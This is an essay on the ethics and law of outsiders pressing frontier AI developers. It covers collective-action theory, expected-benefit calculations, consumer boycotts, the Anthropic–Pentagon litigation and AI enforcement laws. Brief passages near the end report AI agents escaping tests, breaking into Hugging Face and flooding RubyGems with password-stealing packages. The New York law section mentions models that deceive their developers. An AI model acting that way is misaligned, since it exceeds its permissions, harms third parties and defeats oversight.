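Julia Nefsky rejects the assumption that an act has to make a difference to help. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress towards an outcome from those that are superfluous. In her main example, taken from Derek Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel, but the pints together relieve his thirst.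 Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that pouring in a pint can make progress even if no single pint changes how the men feel. She doubts that solidarity alone could explain why people should pour, since someone could show solidarity just as well by holding up a banner and keeping the water.

Nefsky holds that an act can help bring about an outcome as long as the outcome might not happen partly because too few people act that way. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, object that this test is too generous. In an evenly balanced American presidential election, a vote might have a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the result, but by Nefsky's test it has a 50% chance of helping the better candidate win. They would make the strength of a reason to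 act proportional to the act's expected benefit.

They draw on Nefsky's own example of a vending machine that sells granola bars at $4 each and gives no change. Three people trying to rescue a hiker have $5, $10 and a quarter. The first two can buy three bars together, and the quarter adds nothing. If the third rescuer had a dollar instead, it would buy a fourth bar, and there would be a strong reason to put it in. Nefsky can explain why joining a large effort need not be senseless, but outsiders also have to choose between ways of pressing a company, and to do that they need to estimate how much each is likely to achieve.

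### Few companies, many people pressing them

Suppose a billion drivers each cause an equal share of some harm (the figures here are invented). 200 million of them would have to stop driving to cut the harm by a fifth. If five developers each create a fifth of the risk from untested models, one company can cut that risk by a fifth by changing its policy. The decision may rest with three executives, whom an official can name and summon.

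Only a few companies cause the harm, so anyone who persuades one of them to change can make a large difference. But that doesn't mean each outsider can. Firm A may have millions of subscribers, and its managers are no more likely to notice one cancellation than Richard is to notice one lost sale. The problem of small contributions therefore arises again among the people trying to influence the company.

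It does not return for every outsider, because there may be only one enforcement office with power over Firm A and only one reporter with the memo. The fund manager is in between, with a stake that is worth a lot of money but carries a small share of the votes.

Cancelling a subscription also differs from leaving a car at home. The car's exhaust is part of the harm, so a driver who stays at home directly removes a little of it. A subscriber who uses Firm A's model to plan a holiday adds nothing to the risk of a cyberattack, so cancelling reduces that risk only if it changes what Firm A does.

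The fee may still matter morally. Katz argues that a purchase contributes causally to a company's wrongdoing even when it doesn't change what the company does, and that this can make the buyer complicit. Budolfson thinks this charge is weaker when a purchase has no effect, because a purchase whose effect is lost in a long supply chain does not benefit the wrongdoer. This applies less to a subscription, because Firm A certainly receives the fee, even if it would have skipped the test without the money.

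### What pressing can be expected to achieve

The expected benefit of pressing a developer depends on four things:

expected benefit = *p* × *R* × *u* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that pressing decides whether the company complies, *R* is the value of the risk reduction if it does, *u* is the share of that reduction that rivals do not undo, and *C* is the cost of pressing. The formula leaves out the cost of running the test, which Firm A has already promised to bear.

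The figures in this example are invented. The reporter's story has appeared, and Firm A still has not run the test. As before, running the test would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100 people, saving 0.05 lives on average. If saving a life is worth $10 million, *R* is $500,000. Rivals restore a fifth of the risk, so *u* is 0.8.

The enforcement lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that Firm A will run the test only if she sues. A suit would cost her office $50,000, so its expected net benefit is 0.3 × $500,000 × 0.8 − $50,000, or $70,000.

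The subscriber could cancel, which would be an inconvenience equivalent to losing about $10. Suppose Firm A would run the test if 50,000 customers cancelled in protest, but only about 2,000 are likely to, give or take 1,000. The chance that one more cancellation brings the total to 50,000 is practically zero, so the subscriber would bear the inconvenience with almost no prospect of getting the test run.

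Suppose instead that a large campaign is under way and about 50,000 people are likely to cancel, give or take 10,000 (a bell curve with that standard deviation). The chance that exactly 49,999 others cancel is then about 1 in 25,000, so the expected benefit is $500,000 × 0.8 / 25,000 − $10, or $6. The threshold is the same as before, but the likely number is now close to it. The second forecast is also less certain, but that alone would not have been enough, because a campaign likely to draw only 2,000 people, give or take 10,000, would still have almost no chance of reaching 50,000.

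The subscriber could also spend ten minutes, worth $5, on a complaint to the lawyer's office. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that she sues because of it. A suit has an expected benefit of $70,000 after its costs, so the complaint has an expected net benefit of $70 − $5 = $65. An outsider with little influence over Firm A may have more influence over someone, such as the lawyer, who can put real pressure on the firm.

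These results depend heavily on the size of the risk. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10 million, running the test would be worth only $50, and the lawyer could not justify the suit by this test alone. She might still justify suing by the suit's effect on later tests, or because the state ought to enforce its laws. Nye and colleagues accept that special obligations can strengthen a reason to help, so what she owes may not depend on the formula alone.

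### When rivals take over the risk

Kagan's reasoning fails in a different way when someone else would do the same thing anyway. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is thinking of refusing a job in chemical weapons research, and he knows that another chemist will take it if he does. The job has large effects, so George's contribution wouldn't be tiny, but his refusal makes no difference because the research will go on without him.

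Venkatesh finds the same pattern in the clothing industry Young describes, where a manufacturer that treated its workers better might lose its orders to a harsher one. The pattern also appears in climate policy under cap-and-trade schemes, which limit total emissions and let firms trade permits. If one person emits less, that can free a permit for someone else to use.

If the test delays Firm A's launch, some customers may move to a company that also skips tests. If that company is more careless, the total risk may rise, which would make *u* negative. But rivals may also respond to the lawsuit by starting to run their own tests, which would make *u* greater than 1.

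| Rivals' response (invented figures) | *u* | Lawyer sues | Subscriber complains to her office | Subscriber cancels in the large campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They start testing too | 1.5 | +$175,000 | +$170 | +$20 |
| They restore a fifth of the risk | 0.8 | +$70,000 | +$65 | +$6 |
| They restore four-fifths | 0.2 | −$20,000 | −$25 | −$6 |
| They restore all of it | 0 | −$50,000 | −$55 | −$10 |
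| They add more than Firm A removes | −0.2 | −$80,000 | −$85 | −$14 |

The lawyer's suit is worth its cost only if *u* is above one-third. The value of *u* depends partly on what she asks for. A test that delays a launch by a few days gives customers little reason to leave, so rivals can probably restore only a small part of the risk. If she made Firm A stop training new models, a competitor could take most of its business, and *u* might be close to zero.

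Concentration has mixed effects. Training a frontier model costs so much that a new company can't easily take Firm A's place, the way another chemist could take George's. But Firm A's few rivals are large, sell similar products and could serve many of its customers within days. A subscriber who moves to Firm B without asking how it tests its models may face the same safety problem there. Concentration does make oversight easier, because an official can watch five companies far more easily than five thousand and can apply the same rule to all of them.

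### Victims who are few and victims who are many

Harm can also fall on a few victims or be spread across many. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was a company with technical staff, records of the intrusion and the means to hire lawyers. Such a victim can do much of the pressing itself, and outsiders can often help most by supplying evidence.

The people whom Firm A's untested model endangers are in a different position, because any hospital might be attacked but none has much reason to think that it will be. After an attack, the loss would be concentrated in one hospital, which would know exactly what it had lost. The victims of a harm can therefore be diffuse until it is too late to prevent it.

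The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to organise even when all their members would gain. If a group's total gain is *V* and one member receives a fraction *F* of it, that member has a selfish reason to pay for the whole effort only if *F* × *V* is greater than the cost. If the $500,000 value of Firm A's test is split equally among 40 million residents of a state, each gains just over one cent, and nobody would pay for a $50,000 lawsuit to get that. Each resident would also benefit from the safer model without paying, and so has a reason to leave the work to others.

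Firm A keeps most of what it gains from an early launch, so it has good reason to hire lawyers and lobbyists. Olson also expected small groups to organise more easily than large ones. With only five companies involved, outsiders can trace the danger to them, but the companies can also resist together more easily.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so by compelling people to join or by offering members something that non-members can't have. Doctors, for example, joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that people also join for companionship or because they believe in a cause, which helps explain why people join environmental groups even when they gain little personally.

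In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on few people or many. A rule that makes frontier developers test their models imposes costs on a few companies and spreads the benefits across the public. Wilson called the politics of such rules "entrepreneurial" because they usually need someone to take up the cause of people who have not organised, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Weakening the rule would benefit a few companies and expose everyone else to slightly more risk. Wilson called this "client politics", and such changes can pass with little opposition because the losers hardly notice.

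Officials and reporters are well placed to act for people who have not organised. Their employers pay them to do this work, so they can do it even though they each gain only a penny or so from it as residents. But most of the people who contact the lawyer's office about testing rules will work for developers. She should not take the public's silence for contentment, and she has reason to look for breaches without waiting for complaints. The reporter likewise has reason to read the safety framework that hardly any subscriber will open.

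The public did not choose reporters to represent it, and reporters have an incentive to exaggerate the risk because a scandal sells better than a dull account of a test that ran late. Wilson's entrepreneurs have a similar incentive because they often succeed by exposing a scandal or using a crisis. A reporter who acts for people who cannot easily check the story owes them an honest estimate of how likely the harm is.

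### Changing one's own use or pressing the company

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that public debate blames individual users too much for AI's harms. Their examples include the energy that people supposedly waste by being polite to chatbots, proposals for carbon labels on AI products, and companion apps that warn users to be careful when the company could change the design. They think this draws attention away from the companies and governments that could fix the problems.

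The evidence for this crowding out comes mostly from studies of how people discuss climate change, where talk of personal responsibility and systemic causes competes for limited attention. It is a reason to be cautious about campaigns that ask subscribers to use AI less, but it doesn't show that every such campaign backfires. Maitra and colleagues respect people who choose to refuse AI products, but object to relying on those refusals.

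Their complaint fits a wider thesis that concentration changes what outsiders should do and who should do it, but not whether they have duties. The thesis is right about what to do. When a harm has many sources, people can reduce it a little by changing what they consume. With Firm A, they should mostly try to change the company's decisions. Nye and colleagues give a similar example, in which a politician wins office on environmental promises and then breaks them. Volunteers have a much better chance of achieving something if they join a campaign that presses the politician to act than if they spend their evenings criticising the politician's supporters online.

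It is also right that the strongest duties fall on outsiders with a real chance of persuading one company, such as the lawyer and the reporter. A subscriber can often do most by helping them.

A duty to press can exist without a concentrated source of danger, since Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that people should work to change climate law, and Caney's second-order responsibilities apply to governments that tax carbon. But concentration can decide whether a *particular* person has a duty. A reporter may have a duty to publish the memo about Firm A, but would have no duty to publish the fact that one driver had taken a needless trip. The claim about existence therefore holds for outsiders as a whole, but not for each of them separately.

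### Whether unorganised groups have duties

The subscribers might still be able to do together what none of them can do alone. Collins denies that an unorganised group can have duties, but other philosophers disagree. Igneski (2020), in *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, argues that people have a duty as a group to prevent a harm when there is evidence that they can and they know this or ought to. In her view, the group's duty explains the duties of its members.

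Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, shows how this could answer the objection that one person's act is futile. In Schulz's example, Aisha has to get permission for a protest only because her student climate society has a duty to hold one. Outside that plan, the permit would be useless. If the same is true of people who together have a duty to limit climate change, Sinnott-Armstrong was wrong to judge each drive on its own. But a group's duty, Schulz notes, doesn't settle who must do what. Betty could run the publicity and Carlos could paint a banner, or the reverse, so the members need a fair way to divide the work. Kagan raises a related doubt about what people should do when their own duties conflict with those they inherit from a group.

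Much of the debate centers on a case Virginia Held described in 1970. One passenger on a subway train attacks another while five strangers watch. None could stop the attacker alone, but two or more together almost certainly could. Held thinks the five can be responsible together for failing to act.

Holly Lawford-Smith thinks only the individuals have duties. She imagines three friends who find a broken-down car that will move only if all three push. If two refuse, it would be absurd to say the third must push alone, so each friend's duty to push depends on what the others will do. Each friend can still act alone by showing that they are willing, responding when others are willing, and helping to form a group that can make decisions. These steps are often as easy as nodding to another passenger or adding a name to an online list.

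If all five passengers wait and the victim dies, her view lets her say that each of them failed to signal or respond, but not that the five failed together to prevent the death. She accepts this, but many people will feel that it leaves out the worst part of what happened, which Igneski's account captures better.

For Firm A's subscribers, the two views lead to much the same advice. Before the reporter's story, they don't know about the missed test and have no reason to, so even Igneski's conditions are not met. After the story, they know of the breach but not whether enough of them would act. They could find out through a conditional pledge, in which each subscriber promises to cancel if at least 49,999 others make the same promise. If 50,000 sign, they have a common plan and Firm A cannot easily ignore them. With only 2,000 signatures, the signers keep their subscriptions and have lost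 a minute each.

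## Arguments that outsiders should hold back

If 50,000 subscribers signed the pledge and Firm A then ran its test, a critic could ask what gives paying customers the right to decide how an AI company works, even if many people would call the result a success. A reporter who campaigns, a fund manager who spends savers' money on a cause and an official who makes threats may also be overstepping. Any of these outsiders could also be wrong about what would make AI safer.

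### Private pressure and democracy

The political philosopher Waheed Hussain raised the democratic objection in "Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?" (2012). He argued that people who shop by price and quality can treat their choices as private, but that those who shop to change how others behave are using a kind of political power and should act as if they were taking part in making law. Matsuo (2023) explains that a vigilante in this sense uses private purchases to rid society of whatever they think is wrong.

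In outline, Hussain would allow a campaign by consumers if it meets these conditions:

- It takes away nobody's basic liberties.
- It appeals to a reasonable idea of the common good.
- It leaves alone matters that the legislature has already settled.
- The people who run it represent a fair range of the public, discuss their aims and give their reasons openly.
- It aims to bring the issue before the legislature, which has the last word.

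The pledge easily meets the first two conditions. The third is less clear, because California has already decided that large developers must follow their own frameworks. The subscribers would be supporting that decision, but they would be enforcing it without authority, as vigilantes do. They would do better to send their evidence to the enforcement lawyer first and boycott only if she does nothing. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, since people who pay for an AI model are probably richer and younger than the public as a whole.

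Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald argue against Hussain in "Ethical Consumerism: A Defense of Market Vigilantism" (2018) that consumers may sometimes use their buying power for social ends without meeting his democratic conditions, provided they respect other moral limits. Hussain's view also has the odd result that a subscriber who leaves Firm A because of the missed test must take part in something like a legislature, while one who leaves because the app is slow owes nobody an explanation, although Firm A loses the same fee either way.

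Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, defends undemocratic change through consumption if it is "genuinely positive" and stays within moral constraints. But nearly every campaigner thinks their own cause is positive. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether people who may use their buying power to help animals or cut emissions may also use it against pharmacies. Someone who welcomes boycotts over animals or emissions but fears boycotts of pharmacies needs a way to distinguish them that does not depend on who is right.

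Matsuo's answer is a "restrained vigilantism", which gives ethical consumption a larger role than Hussain does but still limits it. People hope for more from such campaigns partly because governments have trouble regulating companies that operate across borders, and this applies strongly to frontier developers. Someone could use Firm A's model in a cyberattack on a hospital in Kenya, but the hospital's patients have no vote in California, so leaving everything to the California legislature would not give them a democratic say either.

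The philosopher Linda Radzik, who has written on boycotts and "social punishment", points out that some people in a boycott may want to avoid complicity, while others want to protest or to punish. Punishment needs the most justification, because it deliberately harms someone for a wrong, and a crowd of customers has no judge to check the facts or limit the penalty. An article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* (2018), summarised by civilresistance.info, defends consumer boycotts and suggests that campaigners should keep them proportionate and transparent. The pledge's signers could meet both standards by publishing their evidence, asking only for the promised test and ending the boycott on the day Firm A runs it. If they continued for another year to punish the company, they would need a stronger justification.

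### What the public says it wants

Polls suggest that most Americans want someone outside the companies to set limits. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

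The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn about AI that would outperform humans. About 64% said either that nobody should develop it until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

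These poll results weaken the charge that campaigners are forcing a minority's preferences on everyone else, but they are less useful for deciding who is entitled to act. The questions were about rules and development in general, and someone who wants the government to make rules may not want subscribers or pension funds to enforce them. Gallup mentioned slower progress in its question but not higher prices, and people might answer differently if the rules added $5 a month to their bill. A poll can support campaigners' claim to share the public's aims, but it doesn't give them any authority, and a majority can be wrong about what is safe.

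### Reporters who campaign and managers who spend other people's money

In the traditional view of journalism, reporters should inform the public and leave campaigning to others. Readers believe a story partly because they think the reporter would have published the opposite if the facts had supported it. A reporter who wants an AI company to lose may be tempted to leave out its explanation, and readers who suspect this will trust later stories less.

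But the reporter can press Firm A by informing people. A fair and accurate story about the missed test may lead the company to run it, even if the reporter never says that it should. The objection does rule out tactics such as urging readers to cancel their subscriptions, or holding the story until a vote when it would do the company the most damage. Professional codes on this differ from country to country.

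The economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument about business in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970. He wrote that an executive who spends the company's money on social causes is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the tax. In his view, the executive should make as much money as possible for the shareholders, within the law and ethical custom, and they can then give to whatever causes they like. The argument extends to the manager of a pension fund, whose savers want a pension and may disagree about AI.

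Friedman expected every company to obey the law, so his objection is weak if the manager only asks Firm A to follow its framework and SB 53 requires that. The objection is stronger if the manager wants Firm A to promise new tests.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied to Friedman in "Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value" (2017). They argue that shareholders care about more than money, and that Friedman's division of labour works only if shareholders can do as much good with their dividends as the company could have done directly. Often shareholders can't. In one of their examples, Walmart can stop selling high-capacity gun magazines much more easily than its shareholders can undo the harm with donations.

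The same is true of Firm A. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test costs the company $300,000, including a short delay, and is still worth $500,000 to the public. If Firm A skips the test and pays out the money, no charity can buy the same safety with it, because no charity has the model. The pension fund's 0.1% share of the cost is $300. If the fund has 100,000 savers, each loses less than a cent, and most would probably agree to that. If the delay cost $300 million, each saver would lose about $3, and the cost to all shareholders would be 600 times the benefit to the public.

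Hart and Zingales therefore want companies and funds to find out what their investors prefer, for instance by letting them vote. Their argument permits the manager to press Firm A when the savers care about the risk. It does not show that the manager owes the public anything, since savers who care only about their pensions could tell the manager to keep quiet. A duty to the public would still need the arguments from vulnerability, complicity or benefit.

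### When officials make threats

Officials have powers that reporters and fund managers lack, and the law limits the use of those powers. The leading American case on indirect pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2024.

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks. In 2017 the department began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members, and some of it broke state law. The NRA alleged that after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and told them she would be less interested in other breaches if they stopped doing business with gun groups, especially the NRA. Vullo also sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties with the NRA.

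All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise an opinion and try to persuade others to reject it, but they may not use the state's power to punish or suppress it, either directly or by pressuring the speaker's insurer or bank. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action aimed at the speech. Courts often consider four factors, none decisive alone. The table applies them to an invented case in which an official objects to Firm A's public campaign against a new testing law and contacts its bank.

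| What courts consider | Closer to persuasion | Closer to coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | A letter explains her view | A call demands an answer by Friday |
| Power over the listener | She has no authority over banks | Her office supervises the bank |
| How the listener took it | The bank files the letter away | The bank drops Firm A and says it had no choice |
| Mention of consequences | None | She hints at an investigation, or offers to drop one |

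In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, but the Supreme Court's rule still stands.

The rule in *Vullo* still allows officials to threaten companies with lawful enforcement. The enforcement lawyer may tell Firm A that she will sue unless it runs the test, because the law lets her sue and the missed test is her reason for doing so. But she may not offer to overlook the missed test if Firm A stops criticising her office. *Vullo* limits how she may enforce the law but doesn't change her duty to enforce it.

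### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

The US government is also a customer of frontier developers, and in 2026 it used this position to try to make one of them loosen its restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, always banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

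In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

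The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on the draft contract.

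The department's main argument, made by Hegseth, was that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation, and noted that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain.

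Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. It agreed that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it.

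Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because the department had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the department was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited *Vullo* and rejected the government's claim that a contract dispute involved no protected speech. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the law in her case, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary".

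The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read a broader law, passed in 2018, to cover a risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions" and concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

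Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had been honest and open about its limits. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, saying the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels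 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The ruling of 25 September remained in force, so the department could keep Claude out of its systems.

The two courts disagree partly because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism. Lin's strongest evidence is that nobody in the government had raised a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The D.C. Circuit could point out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the department acted only when the company rejected the contract. But wanting different contract terms does not explain why companies that don't use Claude for military work should have had to stop buying it. In the order, Lin calls that part of Hegseth's announcement a "secondary boycott".

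The dispute also complicates Hussain's argument. The elected president wanted fewer restrictions and a private company wanted more, so anyone who thinks democratic officials should always make the final decision has a reason to side with the department. Anthropic's best answer is that a supplier may decline to sell, and that Congress can pass a law if it wants to set the limits.

Whether Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to meet a duty depends on whether it owed the military unrestricted use of its models, which the two sides disputed. He used orders, public criticism and the loss of contracts, which other outsiders could also use to demand more testing. Those who want officials to have broad powers over developers should therefore consider what an official with the opposite aims could do with them. Narrow powers that officials can use only after giving reasons, advance notice and a hearing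 are safer for everyone.

Outsiders also supported Anthropic in court. The Clearinghouse lists briefs from investors, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. But OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the department had another supplier before the lawsuits began.

### Mistaken pressure and rules that suit the companies

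Outsiders may press for something useless or harmful. A test they demand can take up the time of engineers who would have found a more serious fault elsewhere, and a delay can send customers to a rival with lower safety standards.

This is a good reason to choose requests carefully and to make the same ones of every developer. If the fund manager sends the same question about skipped tests to every developer in which the fund holds shares, none of them can complain that a rival got an easier time. A law calls for better evidence than a question does, because an outsider can easily drop a question that turns out to be misguided, while a law can take years to repeal.

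A more cynical worry is that outsiders who call for regulation may be serving the companies' interests. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, experts, analysts and former government evaluators said that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and the midterm elections were approaching.

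Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports the criticism that the companies' proposals would partly serve to protect them from smaller rivals. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had called for regulation for several years, which is some evidence against the idea that it took up the cause for a share sale. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A rule can benefit both a company and the public. A careful restaurant may want stricter kitchen inspections because they would hurt its dirtier competitors,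 but the inspections would still make diners safer.

Outsiders should judge a proposed rule on its content rather than on the motives of whoever proposes it. They can ask whether the rule would change what the proposing company already does, whether someone independent could check compliance, and whether a small developer could afford to comply. California's SB 53 does reasonably well on affordability because its heavier duties fall only on large developers. It does worse on changing what companies already do, since each developer writes its own safety framework.

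That creates a problem even for an outsider who asks Firm A only to keep its word. If reporters and officials criticize every broken promise and ignore companies that promised nothing, developers will learn to promise less. Firm A could replace "we will test every model" with "we will test models where appropriate" and publish a short justification. The reporter can discourage this by covering the weakened promise as prominently as the missed test, and the fund manager can ask the board why it made the change.

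## What law and professional codes require of each outsider

The enforcement lawyer can take Firm A to court for skipping its test, but California law does not oblige her to. A legal power lets an official do something, such as sue or fine a company. Discretion is the freedom to decide whether and how to use a power, and a legal duty removes that freedom. Statutes often use "may" to give an official discretion, such as over whether to sue, and "shall" to impose a duty, such as publishing a report.

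### Who can enforce the AI laws

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). The provision that a penalty "shall be recovered" through such a lawsuit specifies how the state collects a penalty but leaves open whether it must seek one.

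California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and their summaries of the risks from internal use. SB 53 gives the office no authority to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI. LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the office learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. It wants the legislature to let the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings. For now, the enforcement lawyer would have to rely on the general investigative powers of California's Department of Justice.

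Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general "may" sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must review the incident reports that developers send, publish a list of the large developers that have registered and, from 2028, produce a yearly report. If a member of the public reports an incident, the office "may" review the report but does not have to. After a hearing, it can also fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day.

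These duties would not cover Firm A's missed test. In the text published by the New York State Senate, a "critical safety incident" requires either harm that has already happened or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A skipped test meets neither condition, so the office would not have to investigate it, although the attorney general could still sue. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws, so a hospital that lost money in an attack could still try to sue Firm A for negligence.

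The European Commission alone enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's escalating powers. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these leave doubts, it can evaluate the model, using independent experts and requesting source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

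The Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The 3% limit also covers withholding information, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 101*, although Christoph puts the limit for that offence at 1%.

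The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not these powers. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure, including how the Commission picks experts and how a company can answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

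The AI Office has as much discretion as the American attorneys general. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with companies as a "first tool of choice" and adds that the office "may" use its formal powers if talks are not enough. If a company offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that signed the voluntary code and to ask more questions of those that did not.

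The Commission first used its powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

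It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such escapes, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The act exempts research and mainly governs models that a company has put on the EU market. Developers must report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for finished products, and the part about property damage seems to refer to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to LawAI, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some built to steal passwords.

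### Why American courts rarely make officials enforce the law

If the enforcement lawyer reads the reporter's story and does nothing, a resident who asks a court to make the lawyer sue Firm A will almost certainly lose.

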